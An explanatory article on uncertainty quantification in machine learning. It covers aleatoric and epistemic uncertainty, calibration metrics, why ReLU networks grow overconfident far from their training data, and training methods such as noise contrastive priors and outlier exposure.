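# Engineering learned models to report high uncertainty where they lack data

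## What does it mean for a model to know that it lacks data?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that report how far each of their predictions can be trusted. A learned model is a function that an algorithm fits to examples, called the training data. Once fitted, it returns an answer for any input of the right format, even if the training data contained nothing similar. Several families of methods are designed to raise the reported uncertainty where such data are missing. They matter most in work such as medical diagnosis or automated driving, where somebody acts on the answer and a person could take over if the model flagged the case.

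Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on photographs of cats and dogs and then gives it a photograph of an airplane. The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

Softmax turns logits of 3 for dog and 1 for cat into a probability of about 0.88 for dog. The exponential keeps every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The classifier therefore has to split all of the probability between cat and dog, even when the input is an airplane. Training proceeds as if the listed classes were the only ones in the world, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

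A cat-or-dog classifier shown an airplane might split its answer 50/50 or call it a dog with 99% probability, because no training example constrained the answer. Even the 50/50 split would be hard to interpret. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (8, 8) and (−8, −8) both give (0.5, 0.5). *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The classifier returns (0.5, 0.5), though a system that scored each label separately might have given both 0.9. A badly blurred photograph of one animal can produce the same output. More photographs that were equally blurred would not settle which animal it is, whereas for the airplane the engineer could add a class or send the picture to a person.

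### Noise and ignorance

The standard names for these two conditions are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer, as they would for the coin, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

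The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setup. Two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement per case may separate cleanly once it has two, which removes what had counted as noise. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) recounts the dispute over whether the two kinds can be separated at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent who must decide at once. It matters when the agent can decline, wait or collect more data.

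A single probability cannot show whether a model is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks data. A coin known to be fair has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and so does a coin whose bias is completely unknown, when averaged over every bias it might have. To tell the two cases apart, we have to keep the candidate models separate and look at how much their predictions vary. Bayesian methods do this with a posterior, a probability distribution over the model's weights given the training data. A deep ensemble does it more crudely, with several networks trained from different random starts.

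### Splitting the total

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and with two classes it peaks at 1 bit for a 50/50 split. Let several models each give probabilities for the same input, and average them. Then

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the entropies is the aleatoric part, the spread within each model's own prediction. The mutual information is the epistemic part. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain it as the amount one would expect to learn about the model's parameters from the correct label for this input. If the candidate models all give the same probabilities, the label gives no evidence for one over another, so the mutual information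 is zero.

If two models both predict (0.5, 0.5) over two classes, their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and all the uncertainty is noise (aleatoric) rather than ignorance (epistemic). If one model instead predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits are mutual information. The coin of unknown bias falls in between. If every bias is equally likely, about 0.72 of the 1 bit is aleatoric and 0.28 is epistemic.

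Neither part can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the total. So if every model in the set assigns 99% probability to "dog" for the airplane picture, the epistemic measure stays near zero, however unfamiliar the picture is.

For numerical predictions the law of total variance gives a matching split:

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the averages

Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's temperature, one at 10 degrees and one at 20, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric part of the total variance is 4, the epistemic part is 25 (each forecast lies 5 degrees from their midpoint), and the total is 29. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out both the variance and entropy versions of this split for neural networks. Alamri and colleagues later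 showed that the two versions follow from one principle, and differ because they start from different ways to score a prediction.

In a toy experiment in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a single network's entropy was a fair guide to noise but a poor guide to missing data. Five networks learned to label points on a line as 0 or 1. Around −4 and 4, where the training labels were mixed, each network's entropy was high. Between −2 and 2, where there was no training data, the networks gave conflicting answers, and the entropy of any single one could be high, low or anything between. Only the mutual information across all five was reliably high there.

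Evidence is mixed on whether the split helps in choosing which inputs to label next. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with uneven noise. After 150 rounds, choosing by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for choosing by total entropy. On a simulated control problem the figures were 1.18 and 0.57, and on a third problem there was hardly any difference. Later results on larger datasets are less favourable. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, found that total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for this purpose, on both tabular data and small images. They suggest that the uncertainty estimates may be at fault, since the selection depends on their quality.

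### How inputs can differ from the training data

Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Inputs can be OOD in different ways. If a model is trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, a pencil drawing of a dog is OOD because of its style, while a photograph of an airplane is OOD because of its subject.

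The drawing is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, so a drawn dog should still be labeled a dog. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, created such shifts by distorting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The airplane is a case of semantic shift, in which the input's correct class was absent from training. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by giving photographs of house numbers to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

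How confident a model should be, meaning how much probability it should put on its top answer, also depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, some answers are still right, so confidence should fall only as much as accuracy does. Under semantic shift, confidence should be low because every available answer is wrong.

OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD because it is close to the training data and easy to confuse with it, while an airplane is far OOD. Valdenegro-Toro lists the dataset pairings researchers commonly use. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near set is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and the far sets include handwritten digits. Near and far OOD have no sharp boundary, so a detection result means little without the names of both datasets.

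### The yardsticks

A scoring rule grades stated probabilities against what happened. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome, coded 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Both are also strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities earn the best expected score. With two classes this is easy to check for the Brier score. If the true chance of dog is p and the model states q, the expected score is

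p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. Absolute error lacks this property. If p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30, so a model scored on absolute error would do best by overstating its confidence.

Calibration is a narrower requirement. It means that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that states the base rate for every input is "perfectly calibrated but uninformative".

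Suppose 70% of the photographs show dogs. A model that ignores the picture and always answers "dog, 70%" has no calibration error. A model that sorts the photographs into two halves, giving each photograph a 95% chance of dog in one half and 45% in the other, also has none if those percentages match the actual share of dogs in each half.

| Measure | Question it answers | Always "dog, 70%" | Sorting model |
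|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Does confidence match accuracy? | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Log score (bits) | The same, with heavier penalties for confident errors | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for errors | Do wrong answers get more uncertainty than right ones? | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy-rejection curve | How accurate are the answers left after the least certain are dropped? | 70% throughout | 75%, rising to 95% with half dropped |
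| AUROC for OOD inputs | Do unfamiliar inputs get more uncertainty than familiar ones? | 0.5 | Cannot be worked out from these figures |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this field, the positive cases may be either the model's errors or OOD inputs, and the two resulting AUROCs are not interchangeable. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their size. A model that is 99% confident when right and 98% confident when wrong has a perfect AUROC for detecting errors, even if half its answers are wrong.

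A model with a high AUROC can also fail on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested whether its entropy could pick out pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still assigned very low uncertainty to some items of clothing.

The accuracy-rejection curve is used in selective prediction, where a model may abstain on some inputs and is judged on the rest. It shows how accuracy on the remaining inputs changes as the most uncertain ones are dropped. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right, and its 20 most uncertain predictions include 8 of the 10 errors, dropping those 20 raises its accuracy to 97.5%. Dropping 20 at random would leave it at about 90%. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, but that number also tends to be higher for models that are more accurate to begin with.

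### Three jobs

The last row of the table covers the problem introduced with the cat-or-dog classifier. We could know everything about the classifier's performance on cats and dogs and still not know what it will do with an airplane. Stating correct probabilities, detecting its own errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are separate abilities. The model that always answers "dog, 70%" states correct probabilities in a limited sense, but it can't detect its own errors or unfamiliar inputs.

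An error detector and a novelty detector should sometimes respond in opposite ways to the same input. A model may well misclassify a blurred image of a common cat breed, so an error detector should flag it, but a novelty detector should pass it because the breed is familiar. A clean drawing of a dog is unfamiliar, so the novelty detector should flag it, while the error detector should pass it because the model may well classify it correctly.

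The difference also appears in full-size experiments. In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared it with more elaborate methods. The single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting far-OOD images. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that the best measure of uncertainty also depends on the task. For selective prediction, the measure should match the loss used to score the remaining answers, while mutual information did best at detecting OOD inputs.

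## Why are ordinary networks confident far from their training data?

An ordinary classifier can grow more confident as an input moves away from all of its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks, a very common family. The proof depends on the shape of the function these networks compute.

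### Linear pieces

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result t through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. So for any input, some units are on (their output is positive) and the rest are off (their output is zero).

As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Its logits are then

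f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a holds one constant per class. When a unit switches on or off, V and a change. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions, with one linear formula in each.

The number of regions is finite, because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns. Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

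As a number α grows, the points αx for an input x move along a ray away from the origin, and eventually away from the training data too. Each region is convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from there on a single formula gives every logit.

### The theorem

Hein and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x, the probability of some class tends to 1 as x is scaled by a growing factor α.

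To see why, write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k in the final region. The logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over another class j is

lead over j = α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed, so the lead grows without limit. Softmax turns these leads into the probability

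p(class k) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−lead over j) over all other classes j)

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

The assumption about rows is there so that a single class ends up with nearly all the probability. If two classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay constant, and they could share the probability at any distance from the data. Even with different rows, two classes can tie in special directions, which is why the theorem includes the words "almost every". Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the network's output is constant. The argument doesn't use the training data, so it would apply equally to a network with random weights.

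Suppose a network with one input x and two classes has logits x and −x. Its confidence for positive x is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. Temperature scaling, a common form of post-hoc calibration, divides all logits by a constant. A temperature of 2 reduces the gap between the logits from 2x to x, so the network still reaches 0.99995, but at x = 10. Rejecting inputs whose confidence is below a threshold doesn't help either, because inputs far enough from the data exceed any threshold below 1.

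Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead attributes the problem to using a single set of weights. However, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the confidence of a simple Bayesian version may still settle above the ideal uniform level.

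*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a similar result for inputs in which only one feature grows and the others stay fixed, under slightly stronger conditions on V. This matters for tables of measurements, where someone might enter a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms.

They also showed that, for sets of networks such as ensembles, entropy and mutual information settle at fixed values far from the data. Those values can be high, because the networks may become certain of different classes, but neither measure keeps rising with distance. The exceptions in their toy experiments lay along decision boundaries, where the theorem's conditions can fail. They left open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that many language models use.

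### Why radial-basis networks behave differently

Softmax alone is not to blame, since another kind of classifier uses it and becomes unsure far away. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes the logit of class k as

f_k(x) = sum over training points x_l of w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each training point adds a bump centered on itself to each class's logit, scaled by a weight w_kl, and γ sets how quickly the bump fades. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

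Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let W be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( W / log(1 + Kε) )

Suppose each class has one training point, at 1 and −1, and γ = 1. Each point has a weight of 2 for its own class and 0 for the other. Then W = 4, and the formula guarantees a confidence of at most 0.51 for any input at least 2.3 away from both points. The table compares this network with the ReLU example.

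| Input x | ReLU network | ReLU network, temperature 2 | RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 | 0.50 |

The ReLU and RBF networks agree at x = 1, where there is data. Beyond that point, the ReLU network's output continues at the same slope, while the RBF network's output shrinks with distance. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

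### How far is far?

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are usually limited to between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured what happens in practice, using networks trained on four sets of small images.

Researchers first multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. These are not huge distances, but most of the results are no longer valid images because some pixel values exceed the maximum of 1. When the researchers forced the values back into the range from 0 to 1, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. These images were odd, though, because multiplying by 8 leaves about seven in eight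 of the values at the maximum.

The results were milder on less contrived images. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on smoothed noise. With ten classes, a fully unsure network would have a confidence of 0.10. The digit network did better. Its mean confidence fell from 0.99 on digits to 0.49 on gray photographs, and its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.996. But its confidence on some of those photographs was as high as 99.6%. The researchers also searched near each noise image for the version that produced the highest confidence, and all four networks averaged 1.000 on the images this search found. Confident mistakes therefore occur on valid images too, but the most extreme ones took a deliberate search.

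Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that realistic shifts in the inputs tend to make predictions more cautious rather than more confident. They tested image and text classifiers, among other networks, on shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the outputs came to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training labels, which is 1/K for K equally common classes.

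In their explanation, training tunes the weights to a narrow set of directions that the training inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs line up with those directions less well, so their features (the numbers that a network's internal layers pass on) shrink from layer to layer, and the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. In the theorem, the features grow instead, because the input is scaled up.

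This account also fits the exceptions Kang and colleagues report. Digits altered to fool the network produced larger features and less cautious predictions. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur shrank the features, but random specks enlarged them and raised the predicted age. The researchers suspect the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

I don't see a conflict between the two sets of measurements.

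A network can become more cautious and still be far from fully cautious. Confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, for example, is lower than 0.95 but far above 0.10.

The theorem also doesn't cover networks with layer normalization, which is common in language models and rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, but a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps them bounded. When they fitted small networks to simple curves, the plain ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those with layer normalization soon leveled off. Bounded outputs still allow high confidence, since a two-class network whose logit gap never exceeds 10 can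 reach a confidence of 0.99995.

### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the architecture by adding a class that stands for "none of these". If G(x) is the list of features in the last internal layer, an ordinary class has the logit w · G(x) + b. The extra class uses the squares of the features instead, with weights that must be positive:

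extra logit = w · G(x)² + b

As the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra class's logit overtakes the others. Suppose we add an extra logit of x² − 6 to the earlier example with logits x and −x. At x = 1 the extra logit is −5, and the leading class keeps its confidence of 0.88. At x = 3 the extra logit equals the leading class's logit. At x = 5 the extra logit is 19 and the leading class's is 5, so the extra class takes almost all of the probability.

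Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any network with this design, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 along a ray. They also proved that, for ReLU networks under a condition like the one in Theorem 3.1, the extra class eventually becomes the most probable in almost every direction. Neither result gives the distance at which this happens, and the first would allow the probability of an original class to settle at 0.99.

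An extra class without the squares has no such guarantee. Its logit is linear like the others, so it ends up largest only in directions where it happens to rise fastest. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that each network wrongly accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Test | Standard network | Plain extra class | Squared extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
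| CIFAR-10 network, noise multiplied by 10,000 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 network, average over six ordinary test sets | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

Squaring the features mattered only on the multiplied noise. On the six ordinary test sets, networks with either kind of extra class did about equally well, and far better than the standard network. Both had trained on 300,000 additional images as examples of "none of these", which probably explains most of that gain. Neither kind of extra class helped on the near-OOD pair in the last row.

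Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, reached the ideal limit of 1/K by another route. A second network estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution, and the combined model reports

p(class k) = q · (classifier's probability for k) + (1 − q)/K

All the weights in the second network's output layer are negative, so as its features grow, its logit falls, q goes to zero, and only the 1/K term remains. This works only if the features keep growing along the ray, which they did in every case the researchers checked. The method also needs a suitable set of outlier images for training. Meinke and colleagues note that an earlier method with a similar far-away guarantee had shown no benefit over training on outliers alone, except on inputs very far from the training data.

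## Can a network be trained to be unsure outside its data?

Standard training scores a network only on its training inputs, so its answers everywhere else are unconstrained. Several methods add inputs from outside the data and penalize the network for confident answers on them. The designer has to choose where these inputs come from and how unsure the network should be on them.

### Noise contrastive priors

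Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, made their outside inputs by adding random noise to the training inputs. They wanted a better prior for Bayesian networks. A prior is the probability distribution over a network's weights before training. The usual prior is an independent normal distribution for each weight, but it is hard to work out what this implies for the outputs, because the effect of one weight depends on all the others. In their tests, a Bayesian network with this prior was overconfident where it had no data. They therefore wrote the prior in terms of inputs and outputs instead.

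For each training input x with label y, the method draws noise ε from a normal distribution and forms a new input x̃ = x + ε. If the inputs are categories, it swaps some of them at random instead. It then sets the target output at x̃ to a wide normal distribution with mean y and variance σ_y². Because the target is centered on y, the network should still guess the original label, but with much less certainty.

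In the simplest version, which finds a single set of weights, the loss is

loss = −average of ln p_model(y | x) + γ · average of KL[target at x̃ ‖ p_model at x̃]

The first term is the usual log score on the training data. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The constant γ sets the weight of the second term.

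Suppose the target is Normal(0, 1) and the network's output at x̃ is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

KL = ln s + (1 + m²)/(2s²) − 1/2

The table gives the penalty for m = 0, both as defined and with the two distributions in the KL term swapped.

| Stated spread s | Penalty | Penalty with the order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
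| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 47.2 |

The order that Hafner and colleagues chose penalizes a spread ten times too narrow about 26 times as heavily as one ten times too wide. The choice of order may matter less than one would expect from this ratio, since both orders give the lowest penalty at the same spread. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no significant difference between the two orders.

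A network with a single set of weights has only one place to put the extra spread, its estimate of the noise, so it still can't separate noise from ignorance. The second version of the method is Bayesian and keeps them apart. It is a variational method, meaning that it fits a simple distribution q over the weights as a stand-in for the exact posterior. Only the last-layer weights that compute the predicted mean μ(x) are random. A separate output σ²(x) estimates the noise. The loss is

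loss = −average of E_q[ln p(y | x, weights)] + KL[target for the mean ‖ q(μ(x̃))]

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The target now applies to the spread of the predicted mean, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The usual variational loss has the same first term, but its KL term compares each weight with its prior separately. Many weights can then revert to the prior and contribute nothing. If the KL term compared outputs instead, only the whole prediction could revert to the target, and this would fit the training data badly. Replacing weights with outputs in the KL term is exact only if different weights always give different outputs. This is not true of neural networks, so Hafner and colleagues present the loss as an approximation.

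### Does uncertainty spread outward from the boundary?

The noised inputs cover only a thin region around the training data. The space outside the data is usually infinite, so it can't be sampled evenly. Hafner and colleagues hypothesize that high uncertainty near the boundary of the data is enough, and that it will spread to everything beyond. They cite earlier work and their own plots of a one-dimensional problem as support.

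The structure of the Bayesian version explains part of the effect. If h(x) is the list of features that reach the last layer and S is the covariance matrix of that layer's random weights, the variance of the predicted mean is

variance of μ(x) = h(x)ᵀ S h(x)

To raise this variance at the noised inputs but not at the training inputs, training has to enlarge S in the directions where the two sets of inputs have different features. Because these networks use a variant of the ReLU, their features change linearly far from the data, and the variance usually keeps growing with distance. But an unfamiliar input whose features happen to match those of the training data still gets a low variance.

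### When the prior helps

The experiments compared four models: an ordinary network, a Bayesian network with the usual prior on weights, the same Bayesian network with the noise contrastive prior, and an "OOD classifier". The OOD classifier is an ordinary network with an extra output for the probability that an input is outside the data. This output is trained to be 0 on training inputs and 1 on noised ones.

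Most of the tests used active learning, in which the model chooses the inputs for which it receives labels. Hafner and colleagues picked each new input with a probability proportional to

(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)²

so an input with an epistemic variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1 is about six times as likely to be picked as one where both are 4.

The first task was to learn a wavy, slowly rising curve with noise that increases from left to right. Labels were available only in two bands, and the models were tested outside those bands. Each model started with 10 labels and gained one more every 1,000 passes through the data. Over 20 runs, both models trained on inputs with added noise did better than the standard Bayesian network, which did better than the ordinary network. The standard Bayesian network ended with a log score of about 10 and the ordinary network with about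 130 million (lower is better). A score that bad comes from predicting a very narrow range around a wrong value.

The second task was to predict flight delays in minutes from eight facts about each flight. The 100,000 test flights took place later than the 700,000 training flights, so the two sets differ slightly. Each model started with 10 labels and added 10 at a time. The two Bayesian networks had similar log scores on the flights they had labels for. On the test flights, the standard network's score got steadily worse as it overfitted, while the network with the noise contrastive prior scored much better and had the lowest error of all four models.

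Hafner and colleagues also repeated the flight task with normal and uniform noise of ten sizes. The Bayesian network with the new prior had a lower error than the standard one at every size, and it had the best log score of all the models when the noise variance was below 0.6. The OOD classifier was more sensitive to noise size, with smaller noise improving its log score but increasing its errors.

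Finally, they trained larger networks on all 700,000 flights at once.

| Model | Log score | Error (root mean square, minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 4.89 | 26.57 |
| Bayesian network, usual prior | 4.38 | 24.59 |
| Bayesian network, noise contrastive prior | 4.38 | 24.71 |
| OOD classifier | 4.38 | 24.68 |

All three networks beat the earlier results, but the new prior brought no further improvement. Hafner and colleagues comment that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when there is a large dataset similar to the test data. With so many flights, nearly every test flight resembles some training flight, so the score hardly depends on how the model handles unfamiliar flights. The prior helped when labels were few, especially when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. It might also help with a flight unlike any of the 700,000,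 but an average score over ordinary test flights doesn't measure that.

All of these tasks involved predicting a number from at most eight inputs. Hafner and colleagues left image classification for future work.

### Priors over whole functions

A noise contrastive prior sets a target for each noised input separately, while a function-space prior also specifies how the outputs at different inputs are related. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process as its function-space prior. In a Gaussian process, the outputs at any list of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and their correlation typically falls as the inputs move apart.

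Suppose every output has a prior variance of 1 and the correlation between two outputs whose inputs are a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). After one exact observation, the remaining variance at distance d from it is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Training pushes the network's distribution over functions toward a prior of this kind, so the designer doesn't need to set a separate target for each input.

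The drawback is the computation, and Hafner and colleagues describe the algorithm as more complex than their own. Rudner, Chen and colleagues tried to make it practical in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). But a computer can compare two distributions over functions only at a finite list of inputs, so the designer still has to choose which inputs outside the data to include.

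### Noise images for classifiers

Hein and colleagues, who proved the theorem about ReLU networks, also tried to teach image classifiers to be unsure about noise. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had random pixel values. The researchers then blurred all of them and restored the contrast.

In their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), these noise images make up half of each training batch. The penalty on each one is the logarithm of the highest class probability. With ten classes, the penalty is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1.

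Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) adds a search for the version of each noise image that gets the highest confidence, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies the penalty to that version.

The table shows the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
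| Smoothed noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most confident image found near noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Neither method made the network less accurate on its own test set, where the error rate was 8.9% for the standard and CEDA networks and 8.4% for the ACET network. CEDA removed the network's confidence on noise, but a search could still find images near the noise on which the network was confident. Only ACET prevented that. Both methods also made the network much less confident on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

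Confidence hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and classroom images. Hein and colleagues say that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images are structured like the training images. The noise images are far from any photograph rather than at the edge of the training data, so this result doesn't directly test the boundary hypothesis. It does show that uncertainty learned in one region may not extend to another.

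The theorem still applies to ACET networks, since they are ReLU networks, but high confidence usually sets in farther from the data. In the test with multiplied noise, the median factor at which it set in rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for handwritten digits, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When pixel values were clipped to the valid range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence fell from over 98% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for digits and CIFAR-100. The share was still 50% for the house-number network.

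### Real images as outliers

If noise is too unlike a photograph, the obvious alternative is to use other photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. The loss has the same form as CEDA's:

loss = cross-entropy on training images + α · cross-entropy between the output on outlier images and equal class probabilities

Cross-entropy on the training images is their average log score. On an outlier image, the second term is lowest when the network gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

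Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with outlier exposure, using a separate collection of photographs as outliers. The second network was better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes on most of the six test sets, but not on handwritten digits, perhaps because digits look so different from the outlier photographs.

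The researchers then tested both networks under covariate shift, using CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, and two other collections of photographs of the same kinds of objects. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on these images, and also reduced it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be unsure over a large and varied set of inputs. The network has learned to spread its probability over all the classes for many unusual-looking images, which may include a foggy photograph of a truck.

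The experiment used a single architecture, one set of outliers and one value of α, with three runs per method, so a smaller α or different outliers might reduce accuracy less. Hein and colleagues saw no such loss with noise, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, not shifted ones. For a system that must work in fog, the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh better detection of unfamiliar classes.

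A network with a class for "other" can still fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs, even though the extra class seems to avoid the conflict, since the network no longer has to express unfamiliarity through its probabilities for the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and then tested it on the remaining classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

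Two is a very small number of outlier types. Rashid and colleagues used a much broader set, and an extra class then worked well on ordinary test sets but still did not help with near-OOD images.

### Distributions over distributions

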